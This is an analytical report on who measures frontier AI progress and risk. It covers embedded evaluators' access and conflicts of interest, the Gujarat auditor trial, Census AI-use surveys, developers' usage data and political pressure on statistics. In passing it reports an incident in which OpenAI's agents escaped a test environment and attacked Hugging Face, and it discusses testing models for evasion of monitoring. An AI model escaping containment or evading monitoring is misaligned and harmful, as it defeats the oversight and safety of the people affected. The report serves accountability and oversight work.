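| METR at Anthropic | Similar to Anthropic's own risk assessors, apart from customer data, legally privileged information and model architecture | Findings without Anthropic's approval, with redactions that METR can publicly dispute |
| SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, at Anthropic | A review of the August risk report's chapter on chemical and biological weapons | Only what Anthropic approves |
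| Apollo at OpenAI | Selected models, training data, monitoring records and staff whom OpenAI has approved | Two reports, from which OpenAI can ask to remove confidential information |

The fullest public account from such access is METR's assessment of how fast Anthropic's research is speeding up, though Anthropic removed most of the key evidence from the published version. Apollo's team of six will spend four months at OpenAI, ending in 2027.

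### How much control the companies keep

In all these arrangements the company appointed the evaluator, so a developer that dislikes a report can choose a friendlier evaluator next time, even if it pays evaluators nothing. Mother Jones reports that OpenAI also gets to approve individual members of some of the research teams. Gyges makes a related objection to Amodei's comparison with banks, arguing that a bank can't remove its supervisors because the law put them there, while any authority METR has inside Anthropic lasts only as long as Anthropic allows. Anthropic concedes that the comparison is imperfect.

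Pay varies more, with METR using its own money and Anthropic paying Accenture, which also has a separate business relationship with Anthropic to promote its AI tools to other firms. On the day Anthropic announced the partnership, more than 100 AI researchers, including Geoffrey Hinton, published a letter that set minimum conditions for an embedded evaluator. A developer should not own or govern the evaluator, the evaluator should have no other significant business with developers, and its pay should not depend on its findings. Accenture appears to fail the condition about other business. Direct payment alone would not violate the letter's conditions, and Anthropic agrees that in the long term the money should come from "pooled or government sources".

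Goodfire's position is even more complicated. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, points out that Anthropic invested in Goodfire in April 2025, so one of OpenAI's main rivals may own part of an organisation that is assessing OpenAI. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, cites a report in The Information that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion. Goodfire turned the offer down. Mowshowitz is glad that OpenAI is getting the help but thinks the arrangement looks a lot like contract work. That seems a fair description, since Goodfire's main readers will be OpenAI's own researchers.

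The rules on publication leave room for disagreement about what counts as a secret. OpenAI can't ask Apollo to cut a finding just because it is unfavourable, but it can ask Apollo to cut the supporting evidence. Apollo can't publish anything it learns from talking to employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it another way. This protects readers from office rumours, but the facts an evaluator can learn only from staff may be the ones the company least wants to confirm. If OpenAI refuses, Apollo can say so and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions.

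An employee with a concern may not be able to discuss it privately with outside evaluators. If someone OpenAI has not approved approaches the Apollo team, the team has to involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. METR had asked developers in October to allow private interviews with staff, which would avoid this.

### METR's money, staff and family ties

METR is a useful example because both companies have admitted it and it has disclosed a good deal about itself. It accepts no payment for its risk assessments and, according to its donation page, no gifts made by employees of frontier developers or at their direction. It seems to have tightened its donation policy, since its founder, Beth Barnes, once wrote in a forum post that it was open to some donations from individual employees, though not from senior decision-makers.

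METR now has more difficulty hiring than raising money. In August it said it had raised $71 million in six months, according to El Destape's *Revelan quiénes integran METR*. The donors include Schmidt Sciences, the Packard Foundation and organisations connected to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and has long worried about AI. Business Standard's *What is METR, the US-based nonprofit evaluating frontier AI systems?* reports that Barnes has said METR still struggles to hire enough researchers.

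METR accepts free access to models and free computing credits. It has disclosed that these, along with its work with unreleased models, "incentivize a cordial relationship with AI companies". The credits should matter less now that METR has $71 million, which can pay for a lot of testing. Access is the harder problem. Of the 15 evaluations of particular models that METR lists, it marks 12 as partnerships. The other three covered models from DeepSeek and Qwen, which anyone can download.

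METR's staff also have close connections with the companies. Barnes previously worked at OpenAI and DeepMind. METR has disclosed that it works from a research centre shared with some developers' staff, and that some people on one of its evaluations had close personal relationships with employees of AI companies. In *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops*, published by Axios, Curi (2026) reports that an Anthropic employee had recently left to join METR. She also reports that METR helped to investigate an incident in July in which OpenAI's agents escaped from a test environment and attacked the AI platform Hugging Face. One of the lead investigators is married to Paul Christiano, who has since joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit foundation. Christiano had earlier run the organisation from which METR grew.

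METR replied that Christiano joined the board after the investigation had ended, and that it takes no funding from frontier developers. The point about timing is a good one, because nobody could have disclosed his board seat before he held it. Still, critics such as David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, doubt that METR is independent. Gyges argues that METR would probably have to recuse itself if it followed the rules for accountants, who can't normally audit people they have lived with or dated.

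The usual defence of evaluators' ties to developers is that the field is tiny. Andrew Freedman of Fathom, a nonprofit that promotes independent checks on AI companies, told NPR that only a few dozen organisations worldwide do this work. Robin Bloomfield, a safety specialist who has worked on nuclear systems, said that people with enough expertise will probably have crossed paths with the people they assess. That is a reason to accept evaluators who used to work for developers, but a weaker reason to let them assess their former employers, friends or possible future employers.

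Many evaluators have adopted AEF-1, a voluntary standard from the AI Evaluator Forum that includes disclosing such conflicts. Bak-Coleman thinks it has serious gaps. Its checklist covers whether anyone on the evaluation works for the developer at the same time, but not whether anyone recently left the developer or has a job offer from it. During METR's assessment of Anthropic, one evaluator was in talks with Anthropic about a job, yet METR could correctly answer "no" to the question about simultaneous employment. METR disclosed the talks separately. The journal *PNAS* asks authors to declare competing interests from the previous 48 months.

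In 2025, Transluce received 32% of its revenue from Anthropic employees and 6% from OpenAI employees, all as unrestricted donations. Transluce's *Independence and Transparency Policy* requires it to publish these shares every year and bars anyone from evaluating a developer in which they or their spouse have a significant financial interest. METR refuses such donations and so has fewer financial ties to developers than Transluce, but its personal ties may be just as close. A single label such as "independent assessor" therefore gives readers very little information about an evaluator's ties to developers.

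None of this shows that METR has softened a finding, and it has publicly criticised parts of Anthropic's February and August risk reports. But readers of a favourable report can't tell whether a friendship made its authors more generous, and the authors may not know either.

### A trial of pollution auditors in Gujarat

The best evidence on whether appointment and pay change what auditors report comes from the Indian state of Gujarat, which required many industrial plants to commission a yearly audit of their air and water pollution. Each plant chose and paid its own auditor, who sent the results to the state's pollution regulator. A plant could hire a different auditor the following year, so it did not need to make the fee conditional on a good result.

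Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan tested an alternative over two years and published the results in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013). They randomly assigned about half of 473 plants to a new system and left the rest under the old one. Under the new system, the researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random and paid the auditor a fixed fee from a central pool. Technical staff then repeated the measurements at a random selection of plants to check the auditors' readings. In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were accurate.

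Auditors working under the old system reported that only 7% of plants broke the limit for particulates (soot and dust), but the repeat measurements showed that 59% did. The auditors' readings clustered just below the limit, which suggests that many of them chose a passing number instead of measuring.

Auditors under the new system were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant met the standard. Auditors who worked under both systems at once also reported more honestly when the plant wasn't choosing and paying them, so the difference can't be explained by the new system simply attracting more honest auditors.

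Plants in the new system also cut their pollution, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations, which is modest compared with the usual differences between plants. The dirtiest plants made the largest cuts. Presumably the plants expected the regulator to learn how much they really polluted and to act on it.

Because Duflo and her colleagues changed how auditors were appointed, paid and checked all at once, their trial can't show how much each change contributed. A government that copied only the central pool might get a smaller improvement. For instance, if auditors were randomly assigned but nobody repeated their checks, a lazy auditor could still invent numbers.

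### Company-funded drug studies

Gujarat's auditors often reported false numbers. Research on medicines shows that a sponsor's interests can also be associated with more favourable results when studies look sound. Andreas Lundh and colleagues reviewed this research for Cochrane, an organisation that combines evidence from medical research. The 2017 version of their review, *Industry sponsorship and research outcome*, drew on 75 papers to compare drug and device studies funded by manufacturers with studies funded by others.

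Industry-funded studies were 27% more likely to report that a treatment worked and 34% more likely to reach a favourable overall conclusion. If 60 of 100 independently funded studies favoured the product, one would expect about 80 of 100 industry-funded studies to do so. The conclusions of industry-funded studies also agreed less often with their own results.

Yet these studies did no worse on the standard checks of research quality, and they did better on blinding, which keeps people from knowing who received which treatment. The bias may come from decisions those checks miss, such as which rival drug or dose to compare with, or which studies to publish. Companies may also fund trials mainly when they already expect a product to work. Unlike the Gujarat experiment, the review didn't assign funding at random, so it can't show that sponsorship caused the whole difference.

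AI developers can make similar choices without falsifying anything. OpenAI's headline score for Astra on ARC-AGI-3 was accurate but depended heavily on the choice of harness. An outside evaluator who only confirms that a company ran its chosen test correctly would miss the harness's effect. Evaluators therefore need some say over what is tested and how, and it would help if they published their planned tests before seeing results, as medical researchers do when they register a trial.

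A drug company nearly always wants its product to look effective, but an AI developer sometimes wants a low score, so evaluators can't just adjust every sponsored result downward.

### What would carry over to AI

Central payment would be the easiest part of the Gujarat system to copy. Random assignment is harder because AI evaluators specialize. A pollution auditor can take the same measurements at any plant, while SecureBio knows biology and Goodfire studies the insides of models. Evaluators also need time to learn a company's systems. METR spent 11 weeks at Anthropic and relied heavily on two of its researchers. Choosing a new team at random each year would lose much of that knowledge. A sensible compromise would be for an outside body to exclude evaluators with conflicts of interest, choose at random among those qualified for a particular question, and keep them in place for a few years.

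The comparison is weakest for repeat checks. A chimney emits a definite amount of dust at a given moment, so a second inspector can find out whether the first one got it right. An AI model's capability often has no such true value. If one team measures a success rate of 20% on a set of hacking tasks and another gets 60%, both may be honest, because the second team may have used a better harness or more computing power.

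A second team could still repeat some of the tests with the original settings to check whether the evaluator had reported the results accurately. It could then try its own settings to see whether the evaluator had underestimated the model. A model that solves a task without cheating or having seen the answer has shown that it can do the task, while a failure may only reflect a poor attempt. A central pool could therefore pay a bonus to evaluators who demonstrate a dangerous ability that others missed, much as Gujarat's auditors earned more for accuracy.

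This wouldn't work as well for questions about a model's behaviour. One attempt to evade monitoring shows that a model can do this, but not how often it does so in normal use. Testers could instead train a flaw into a model and see which evaluators find it. Evaluators who miss it would probably miss natural flaws too, but finding it is weaker evidence that they would find natural ones.

Gujarat also had a regulator that received the reports and could punish polluters. An embedded evaluator can warn the public, but the company decides whether to change anything, unless a regulator such as the European Commission intervenes. More honest reports might therefore change developers' behaviour less than they changed the behaviour of Gujarat's plants.

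### Pooled funding and accreditation

*A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) proposes a central pool much like the one in Gujarat. Each large developer would pay in 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI, and the fund would choose and pay the assessors. An independent nonprofit would run it, with advice from industry and civil society. Assessors would have to move on from a company after a set period, as auditors of listed companies in Britain do.

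The leading companies' capital spending at the time ranged from $19 billion to $100 billion, so each would have paid roughly $10 million to $50 million. Anthropic's planned $1 billion over five years comes to $200 million a year, at least four times as much. The two sums may not cover the same things, but the comparison suggests that a company could afford to contribute considerably more to a pool.

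The proposal's main weakness is that joining would be voluntary. A pool removes a company's power to choose and pay its assessors, but a company that objected to the pool's choice could stop contributing or refuse to let the assessors in. Koivula and Tlaie also suggest that the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, could start the fund. Its members would then help write the founding rules, which could be hard for the nonprofit to change later.

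Accreditation, in which a recognised body certifies that evaluators are competent and independent, would help outsiders judge which evaluators to trust. At a 2024 workshop that Freedom to Tinker describes, Lama Ahmad of OpenAI said the growing field lacked clear frameworks showing which evaluators were trustworthy in which areas. Koivula and Tlaie would base accreditation on agreed standards for methods, transparency and impartiality. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a nonprofit that promotes outside audits, has focused more on how thorough audits are. *Frontier AI Auditing*, which it led, defines four levels of assurance, from a time-limited audit of one system to continuous checks designed to work even if the company tries to deceive the auditor. These levels would let readers distinguish a four-day test from a four-month stay.

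Accrediting evaluators wouldn't be enough if developers still decided how long each evaluation could last. SecureBio disclosed that OpenAI agreed to give it five business days with Astra before release, but that it got four. AEF-1 says an independent evaluation often needs at least 20. Dave Kasten of Palisade Research, which studies what AI systems can do, told NPR that evaluators often get just 10 to 14 days' notice to test a model before its public release.

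The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) warns that a badly designed system could protect AI companies more than the public. It cites a 2021 New York City law that required audits of AI hiring tools but seems to have been too narrow to change employers' behaviour much. Accreditation carries a similar risk, because people may mistake a certificate for a narrow test for approval of the whole company. It could also shut out critics if established evaluators wrote the entry rules. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, welcomed embedded evaluators but said a handful of organisations shouldn't control oversight.

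### Publication rights and what access is worth

Anthropic's three tiers of access for evaluators are a starting point for rules on publication. Evaluators in the lowest tier need Anthropic's approval to publish, while those in the upper two don't and can publicly dispute any redactions. Letting every tier publish without approval would be a simple improvement, since a company could still protect its secrets by redacting them. Without that right, readers cannot tell whether a report is missing because its findings were unfavourable or because it was never finished.

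OpenAI wants outside assessors to give it time to fix problems before they publish (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*). That is reasonable for a security hole that an attacker could exploit, but the delay should have a fixed limit. Otherwise, a company could postpone an embarrassing report by continuing to work on the problem. METR's October proposal called for timely publication and for openness about redactions and limits on access. It would be better still if someone other than the company settled disputes over redactions, after seeing the full text.

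Good terms still don't guarantee a good evaluation, a point Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) makes in its title. In the Hugging Face investigation, according to Mother Jones, the three outside researchers had a total of six days on site at OpenAI. They had so much to read that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, and one of them, Ryan Greenblatt, said the agents' output often missed key details or was wrong. A larger team with less material might have produced stronger evidence. Readers can judge such an investigation only if the evaluators say who selected the records, how much of the material a person checked, and what they asked for but didn't get.

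Evaluators are in a weak position to demand more time or better terms. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told NPR that their work is rushed because the companies "have all the bargaining power". A developer can find another evaluator or release the model without one, but an evaluator that refuses the developer's terms loses its access. Kokotajlo wants laws that require outside evaluations and specify how extensive they must be. Such a law would also make a pooled fund more useful, because a developer could no longer escape an evaluator it disliked by leaving the pool.

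## Surveys of AI use by the US Census Bureau and usage data from developers

Outside evaluators can examine a developer's internal information only on terms the developer accepts. A government can measure how widely people use AI without that access, by asking people and businesses directly. The US Census Bureau surveys businesses about their AI use every two weeks, and no developer can block the survey or edit its results.

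The bureau's figures measure how far AI has spread through the economy, not what the best models can do or how fast they are improving. A business may use AI every day only to tidy up emails, while a model that could do much harder work goes unused because it costs too much or nobody trusts it.

### How the Census Bureau counts businesses that use AI

The bureau's Business Trends and Outlook Survey samples about 1.2 million businesses. The bureau divides them into six panels of about 200,000 and contacts a different panel every two weeks, according to U.S. Census Bureau's *Business Trends and Outlook Survey (BTOS) Data*. Each business therefore gets the questions every 12 weeks for a year. The survey covers nonfarm employers with receipts of at least $1,000, so it leaves out self-employed people with no staff (U.S. Census Bureau, *Business Trends and Outlook Survey Supporting Statement A*,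 2025).

Until November 2025, the bureau asked whether a business had used AI "in producing goods or services" in the previous two weeks. Since 17 November 2025, it has asked about use "in any of its business functions". *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”* (Willison, 2026) sets out both versions and a third that the bureau adopted in October 2026.

| Period | What the bureau asked about | Businesses answering yes |
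|---|---|---|
| September 2023 | AI in producing goods or services | 3.7% |
| Early 2024 | AI in producing goods or services | 4.6% |
| September 2025 | AI in producing goods or services | 10% |
| November 2025 | AI in any business function | 17% to 18% |
| July 2026 | AI in any business function | 22% |
| Early October 2026 | AI in any business function | 24.6% |
| 19 October to 1 November 2026 | "Super Intelligence" in any business function | 24.2% |

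The Economic Innovation Group, a Washington think tank, gives examples of AI uses that fall outside the production of goods and services, such as creating marketing materials or organising tax information. A firm that used AI only for such work should have answered no in September and yes in November, so the rise from 10% to more than 17% over those two months doesn't mean that AI use grew that fast.

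Nobody can tell how much of the rise came from the new wording and how much from real growth. Multiplying the old figures by 1.7 would join the two series, but this assumes that marketing and accounting uses had always grown at the same rate as uses in production. Linking the series reliably would require putting the old and new questions to comparable groups of businesses at the same time.

Each series is still useful on its own. Under the old question, the share of businesses using AI nearly tripled in two years, and under the new one it rose by about four percentage points in eight months. Short-term changes can be misleading, however. In September 2025, the investment firm Apollo published a chart that seemed to show AI use falling among businesses with at least 250 employees. Willison updated the chart and found that under the new question, use in this group rose from around 30% in February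 2026 to around 40% in October. Large businesses clearly didn't abandon AI, but because the question changed, it is impossible to say how long the earlier dip lasted.

The bureau also asks whether businesses expect to use AI within six months, which gives a rough check on their answers. About 9% expected to at the beginning of 2025, and the Federal Reserve (2026) notes that actual use at the end of June was in line with that. In the winter of 2025–26, businesses expected use to reach 22% within six months, and the July survey showed that it had. This suggests that businesses understood the question consistently, though they could be consistently wrong about what counts as AI.

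### Why other surveys find much more AI use

The bureau added more detailed questions about AI to the survey between November 2025 and February 2026. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a Census working paper, reports that 18% of firms used AI in a business function, and that these firms had 32% of employees. The second figure is higher because bigger firms are more likely to use AI. In 23% of firms, which had 41% of employees, workers used AI for work-related tasks, sometimes without the firm having formally adopted it. An official planning help for workers would want the 41% figure, while one studying small businesses might want the 18%.

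*Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia and found that 69% of firms actively used AI. But the executives used it for only 1.5 hours a week on average, and nine in ten said it had not affected employment or productivity at their firm over three years. A yes-or-no question about AI use puts a firm that tries a chatbot once a fortnight in the same group as one that has rebuilt its business around AI. The Census supplement gives a better idea of how deeply firms use AI. More than half of the firms that used it did so in three or fewer business functions, most often sales and marketing.

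### Anthropic's records of what people ask Claude to do

Few businesses could tell the Census Bureau exactly what each employee asks an AI system to do, but the system's developer has a record. In February 2025, Anthropic began publishing an analysis of such records, the Anthropic Economic Index. Axios' *Anthropic's "index" tracks AI economy* (2025) reports that, for the first edition, Anthropic started with about a million conversations over seven days and kept only those about work.

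To protect privacy, Anthropic uses a tool called Anthropic Insights, formerly Clio. Claude reads a sample of conversations and answers the same questions about each one. The tool then groups similar answers, describes each group and drops any group with too few conversations or users. Anthropic's researchers see the descriptions and totals, not the conversations.

The Index matches conversations with tasks in O*NET, the US Department of Labor's catalogue of occupations. The government supplied the list of tasks, but Anthropic chose the other categories. In January 2026, Anthropic added five measures: how complex a task is, how much skill it needs, whether it is for work, study or personal use, how much the AI does by itself, and whether the AI succeeds (Anthropic, 2026). Claude makes all these judgments, including whether it succeeded.

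About a third of conversations on Claude's website in November 2025 involved computer and mathematical tasks. Anthropic also reported that in 49% of occupations, people had used Claude for at least a quarter of the tasks, up from 36% in the first edition of its report. Some of the increase may be because the later figure pools several samples, which gives each task more chances to appear.

The Index also shows how use differs from capability. METR put Claude Sonnet 4.5's 50% time horizon at about two hours. In Anthropic's usage data, the same model succeeded half the time on tasks of about 3.5 hours for customers who connect their own software to it, and on tasks of about 19 hours on the website. Anthropic explains that people can break a long task into steps and correct Claude as it works. They also tend to bring tasks they expect to succeed. If they stopped bringing hard tasks, Claude's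 success rate would rise even if the model had not improved.

OpenAI also publishes reports on how people use ChatGPT. Anka Reuel of Stanford told Guo, in *We still don’t know how people are really using AI*, that there is "no independent source to corroborate" the companies' usage data. The companies can also leave out whole subjects. *AI Fiction in the Wild* (2026) points out that recent reports by two AI companies don't mention erotic content. Its own evidence comes from WildChat, a collection of more than a million chatbot conversations that anyone can read. The participants agreed to publication in exchange for free access to a chatbot, and they may not be typical users.

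A developer's categories can influence policy for years. In 2023, an OpenAI-led study gave each occupation an "exposure" score for the share of its tasks that an AI tool could help a worker do in half the time or less, without lower quality. These scores estimate what AI could do, so they don't measure adoption. Lund, Euyang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Exposure Scores*, find that policy studies still rely on them. They cite a repeat of the exercise with three newer models, in which average exposure differed by a factor of 3.6. Lund and colleagues work at Cohere, a competing developer, but other researchers did the repeat.

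### Outside researchers study Claude's users

The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Grounding AI Policy* (2024) urged AI companies to try sharing usage data with researchers. In spring 2026, Anthropic piloted this with the Social and Language Technologies Lab at Stanford, the Human Information Processing Lab at Oxford, and METR. Each group wrote its own questions, and Anthropic ran them on about 250,000 conversations from April and May.

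The researchers controlled their questions and conclusions but little else. According to Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026), the company chose groups it already knew, helped them phrase their questions for its tool and paid for the analysis. It could review their work for privacy, confidential information, accuracy and material that might help people break its rules, but it couldn't stop them from publishing unwelcome findings. The researchers did not see any conversations. Anthropic removed or edited fewer than 5% of the categories in each study, mostly ones describing how users had got around its safeguards, and told the researchers why.

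*Human–AI Collaboration at Scale* (Shao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) reports the Stanford group's study of what work people bring to Claude and how much control they keep. It found that 56% of the conversations that contained a task to assess involved consequential work, meaning work that affects others, is hard to undo or has serious consequences if it goes wrong. Anthropic (2026) summarised this as "over half of Claude conversations". But 34% of all conversations contained no task to assess, so the share of all conversations is about 37% (0.56 × 0.66). Outsiders could spot the difference because the Stanford group published its own paper.

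Shao and colleagues also found that people led the work in 72% of conversations, while Claude worked alone or with minimal human input in 18%. Anthropic's own Index had classed 45% of conversations in November 2025 as automation. The samples come from different months, but different definitions probably explain much of the gap. Readers of the two reports could therefore get very different ideas of how much people delegate to Claude.

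All these percentages depend on Claude sorting conversations correctly, and the Stanford group could check this only on public data. For each question, they compared an AI model's answers with their own on ten WildChat conversations. The model initially agreed with them 56% of the time, so they reworded the questions until it agreed every time. This is weak evidence of accuracy, because a classifier that is right three-quarters of the time would get all ten right about 6% of the time by luck (0.75¹⁰), even without rewording to fit those ten. Anthropic also reports that some questions that worked well on WildChat produced misleading categories on Claude's data. It removed the results of one of Oxford's questions for this reason.

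Oxford's early results link people's feelings to Claude's behaviour. For example, people were more positive when Claude was warm and pushed back more when it refused or disagreed. The study can't show which caused which. METR is studying how much time Claude saves programmers, using a method it tried earlier in *Exploratory transcript analysis for estimating time savings from coding agents* (2026). The method divides the estimated time a task would take without AI by the time it takes with AI, so a ten-hour task finished in two hours gives a factor of five. METR's preliminary results suggest that newer models save more time. Neither group had finished its write-up by the start of December.

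### What each source covers and how quickly it reports

| | Census business survey | Anthropic Economic Index | Outside researchers' pilot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage | American employers outside farming, whichever AI they use | Anthropic's customers in many countries | Individual customers on Claude's free and paid consumer plans |
| Detail | Yes or no every two weeks, with occasional questions about functions and tasks | About 3,000 kinds of work task, with ratings by Claude | Whatever the researchers ask, as summarised by Claude |
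| Time from data to publication | Four days for the core question, three months for the AI supplement | About two months for the January 2026 edition | About six months for the Stanford study |
| Who controls it | Census Bureau, subject to White House approval | Anthropic | Researchers set the questions, while Anthropic controls the data and tool |

The pilot's main gap is the lack of data from business accounts and from companies that build Claude into their own software, so it provides little information about the organisations the Census Bureau surveys. Anthropic's Index does include some business use, but neither source can show what people do with a competitor's model, or what they do with Claude's answer after they close the conversation.

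Official statistics can come out quickly. The Census Bureau finished collecting one round of answers on 18 October 2026 and published the results on 22 October. More detailed work takes longer. USAFacts' *How many Americans are using AI* (2026) notes that the bureau asked households about AI in June 2025 but published the results only in April 2026. Several generations of models had come out in between.

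### Political pressure on official statistics

A statistical agency can depend on politicians even if it doesn't need AI developers. On 1 August 2025, President Trump dismissed Erika McEntarfer, the commissioner of the Bureau of Labor Statistics, hours after her agency reported weak job growth and cut its estimates for the previous two months by 258,000 jobs. He claimed without evidence that the figures were rigged. Such revisions are routine because many employers reply late to the agency's survey.

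The commissioner doesn't compile the monthly figures, so replacing her didn't by itself change them. But her successors know that they can be fired over an unwelcome number. This matters for AI because the agency's employment figures would be among the main evidence if AI began to replace workers on a large scale. The Census Bureau, for its part, belongs to the Department of Commerce, which also promotes American AI abroad.

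The White House has already affected the AI survey more directly. On 29 September 2026, Trump ordered federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". Twenty days later, the Census Bureau began asking businesses whether they used "Super Intelligence or SI (formerly referred to as Artificial Intelligence or AI)". In the first results, the share answering "do not know" rose from 9.6% to 13.9%, according to IBTimes UK's *More US Businesses Say They 'Do Not Know' Whether They Use AI*. The share answering yes fell from 24.6% to 24.2%, but among businesses that gave a definite answer it rose from 27.2% to 28.1%. Whether reported use rose or fell therefore depends on whether the "do not know" answers are counted.

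The new name may well have confused people, since "superintelligence" usually means a hypothetical system that surpasses human intelligence. But successive survey rounds go to different panels, so some of the change could come from surveying different businesses. A better comparison would be with the same panel's answers 12 weeks earlier.

The White House's budget office has to approve the survey's questions, and in 2025 this process protected their quality. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Non-Substantive Change Request* records that the office approved the AI supplement on condition that the bureau submit the final questions after cognitive testing, which checks how people understand the questions. The 20 days between Trump's order and the new wording left little time for such testing.

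Outsiders could at least see the change, because Willison found the new wording in the bureau's public data file and could redo the calculations from it. Private surveys offer another check, but they would reveal only a large distortion in the official figures, because honest surveys can produce figures as far apart as 18% and 69%. It would be safer if the bureau's statisticians decided the wording and asked the old and new questions side by side whenever it changed.

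## Arguments for developers, governments and independent researchers as measurers

Some people think developers should do most of the measuring, because nobody can test an unreleased model without the help of the company that built it. But some measurement doesn't require that help. The Census Bureau, for example, can count AI users on its own. Other people favour governments, because they can pass laws, or independent researchers, because they don't sell models. Each argument depends on several premises, some much stronger than others.

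### The argument for developers

1. Only developers have the unreleased models and internal records that show how fast AI is improving.
2. Developers know their systems better than anyone else does.
3. Developers' reports are accurate enough for others to rely on.
4. Developers should therefore do the measuring.

Developers control the models and records, but they can share them. By May 2026, the American government's testing centre had completed more than 40 assessments, some of unreleased models, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models*. METR spent 11 weeks studying Anthropic's internal records. However, METR never got to run Anthropic's unreleased models, and each additional person with access could leak secrets. These are reasons to choose outsiders carefully. Measurement requires developers' cooperation because they control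 the evidence, but they don't have to be in charge of it.

A White House official has also made the claim about expertise. Hatheway (2026), in *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models*, supports it with figures showing that private owners hold nearly 80% of the world's AI computing power and that nearly 70% of new AI PhDs go straight into the private sector. But Hatheway draws the opposite conclusion, that a government can't really enforce rules if the only people able to audit AI systems work for the companies it regulates. Where experts work depends partly on pay, which governments and foundations could raise.

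Developers' expertise is a good reason to ask them how to get the best performance from a model, but a weaker reason to let them choose the test or interpret the result. OpenAI worked out which two settings were lowering its score on ARC-AGI-3, which an outsider might never have discovered. But OpenAI also recommended SWE-bench Pro, and outsiders found faults in it before OpenAI did. Specialists in disease or military hacking may also know more than a developer about which abilities would help an attacker.

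### Reasons to overstate or understate progress

The premise that developers' reports are accurate enough is the hardest to defend, because a company can benefit from reporting a high figure in one setting and a low one in another.

Alper, Barany and colleagues (2026), in the *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics*, warn policymakers that the technology industry has a "strong commercial incentive" to overstate what its products can do. They advise officials to consult experts instead of relying on press releases. They object that companies often announce mathematical results without a research paper, so other mathematicians can't evaluate them properly, and that companies use this publicity to present success at particular mathematical tasks as a measure of general reasoning. They have their own interests, since they fear that AI companies will gain too much influence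 over mathematics, but impressive results plainly do help to attract customers and investors.

A low figure is more useful to a developer when a high one would bring duties. Under the EU's Code of Practice, for example, a low score can help a developer avoid outside evaluation. Anthropic's public risk report in August also made the speed-up in its research look smaller than the private version did.

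Readers therefore have to ask what the company stood to gain from each figure. Comparing what a company tells different audiences also helps. In November, Anthropic told prospective investors that it might soon cross its threshold for dramatic acceleration. That sounded more urgent than its August statement, though its research had also advanced since then.

Developers have an incentive to distort their results, but that doesn't prove they do. For example, OpenAI published evidence that its own model had been exposed to problems from SWE-bench Verified, and Anthropic let METR publish criticism of its risk reports. A developer's figure deserves more trust when publishing it could hurt the company, or when outsiders can repeat the test.

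### The argument for governments

1. Governments can compel companies to disclose evidence.
2. They can keep evidence secret when publishing it would be dangerous.
3. They can apply one yardstick to every company.
4. They have the staff, speed and freedom from political interference to measure well.
5. Governments should therefore do the measuring.

A government can compel disclosure only if the law allows it. The European Commission has had this power since August 2026, while the British institute and the American centre test unreleased models by agreement with developers. None of the bills to give the American centre permanent legal standing had passed when Tom's Hardware reported on it in May.

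One government can also obstruct another's testing. Stan (2026), in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*, reports that the White House wanted American officials to review new OpenAI and Anthropic models before the British institute tested them, "because they're American companies". Britain could therefore lose early access to a model even if the developer was willing to provide it.

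Secrecy is an advantage when officials keep a hacking test from attackers and still publish the results. But officials can also keep the rules secret. Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, describes a coalition of left-wing and right-wing groups that wants the White House to publish its framework for reviewing frontier models. Large companies had already seen the framework, but open-source developers largely had not. Companies that know the rules in advance can prepare for them, which undermines the idea of a common standard for everyone.

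A common way to measure AI progress would be valuable if its rules were public. Independent groups such as ARC Prize already test different companies' models under equal conditions, but they can't make a reluctant company provide an unreleased model, whereas a government with the right law can.

Low pay makes it hard for governments to recruit experts, and the risk of losing the job because of a former employer may deter even those who would accept a pay cut. Collin Burns gave up Anthropic equity and moved across the country to direct the American centre, but the White House pushed him out in April after four days.

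Governments can measure AI progress quickly, even though they are slow to pass laws. The Census Bureau can publish AI figures within days, but Britain's AI Security Institute took three months to publish its February estimate of progress in hacking. A fixed publication schedule would prevent some of this delay.

Political interference is harder to prevent. PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) calls the American centre an independent division of the Commerce Department, although its staff informally report to the White House. Congress could give the director a fixed term and require the centre to publish its findings, removing only dangerous details. Without such protection, political leaders can choose which results the public sees, much as a developer can.

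### Anthropic's proposal for legal duties

In its Advanced AI Framework, published in June, Anthropic (2026) writes that "self-assessment is not enough" and proposes roles for developers, governments and independent researchers. The framework covers developers that train models with more than 10²⁵ computing operations and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research and development. They would have to test their models for risks from biological weapons, hacking, loss of control and automated research, and publish a risk report at least every six months.

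At least one qualified independent evaluator would see the full report, get access to the company's most capable models and publish a review. The evaluator would have to state in the review whether the company's redactions were appropriate. To stop companies from choosing the most lenient evaluator, a government agency could rate evaluators and assign the best ones at random in high-stakes cases. The Gujarat experiment, which included random assignment, supports this idea. The framework also suggests that a government could eventually do the evaluations itself.

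Anthropic had supported state laws that rely on transparency, but its *Policy on the AI Exponential* argues that AI is now advancing too quickly for transparency alone to be enough, so governments also need the authority to block dangerous models. New rules would cost Anthropic money, but they would also require its competitors to do what it already does voluntarily. That gives Anthropic a commercial reason to support the rules, though it doesn't make them bad rules.

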